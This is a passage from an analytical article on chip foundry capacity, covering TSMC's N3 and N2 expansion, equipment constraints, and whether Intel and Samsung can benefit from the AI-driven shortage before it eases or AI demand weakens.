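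Even with enough money, chipmakers may not be able to get the machines they need. In October TSMC said equipment supply was tight. In July Intel was "aggressively locking in" orders for tools and speeding up work on its cleanrooms. Samsung needs much of the same equipment for its Taylor plant. All three companies buy from the same few toolmakers, so in the short run a machine sold to one is not available to the others.

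TSMC has an advantage in adding production because it can convert old lines. Tom's Hardware reports that N3 uses 85% to 90% of the same tools as N5, TSMC's 5-nanometre node. TSMC therefore needs relatively few new machines to convert an N5 line to N3, whereas Intel and Samsung have to equip Fab 62 and Taylor from scratch.

### How long the opening lasts

The first of TSMC's new N3 fabs, in Tainan, will start production in the first half of 2027. According to 张, the second Arizona fab should follow in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned, and another Tainan fab in the first half of 2028. The Kumamoto fab is also due in 2028 and, at the usual pace, may not reach full output until 2030.

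TSMC plans to more than double N2's yearly capacity in 2027. N2 was still starting up for much of 2026, so TSMC can do this without doubling monthly capacity from one December to the next. Even so, going from 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by mid-2027 would add half the capacity of Intel's Fab 52 in six months.

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for about two years, until early 2028. The shortage had not eased by September, when *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity and that Amazon's chip unit had obtained more of N3. In October, Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large. 郑 reports that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts while TSMC was building capacity.

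Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, and Apple's first Intel-made chips should both reach volume production between late 2027 and 2028. If Chiam and colleagues are right, TSMC's supply will catch up with demand at about the same time, leaving Intel and Samsung little time to benefit from the shortage. If demand keeps growing, the shortage could last until 2029 or 2030. A chip designer has to choose a foundry two to three years before it needs the chips, so a company that chooses Intel or Samsung at the end of 2026 either expects the longer shortage or wants a second manufacturer for other reasons.

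### If demand for AI weakens

In a slump, TSMC's factories would probably fill before Intel's and Samsung's. TSMC's process is the safest choice for most designers, and with wafers easy to get, few would pay for a second layout to use another foundry. Products already designed for Intel or Samsung would mostly stay there, because moving them back to TSMC would also take money and time, but the two companies would lose the next generation of orders.

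TSMC would still suffer, since it has nearly 20 factories under construction. But it held about $126 billion in cash and securities in September 2026, and it can move some equipment between nodes. Global Semi Research writes that TSMC could switch some of its planned N3 lines to N2 if customers moved on from N3.

Intel is partly hedged against a drop in AI demand. AI data centres have made memory scarce, which has raised PC prices and hurt Intel's laptop sales. If AI companies bought less memory, PCs would become cheaper and Intel could use more 18A wafers for its own laptop chips. But it would also lose server sales, which have driven its recovery.

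Samsung's memory profits cover its foundry's losses, and those profits depend heavily on AI. A slump in AI demand would reduce both the foundry's orders and the money that keeps it running. Tesla might still need chips for its cars and robots, but it has paid nothing in advance.

Both companies have delayed or cancelled factories for lack of committed customers. Samsung delayed Taylor, and in July 2025 Intel cancelled a €30 billion project in Germany, less than a year before it ran short of capacity. Intel could also delay or cancel Fab 62. It has not officially assigned the fab a process, and it can finish the building and wait to buy the machines, which make up most of a fab's cost.
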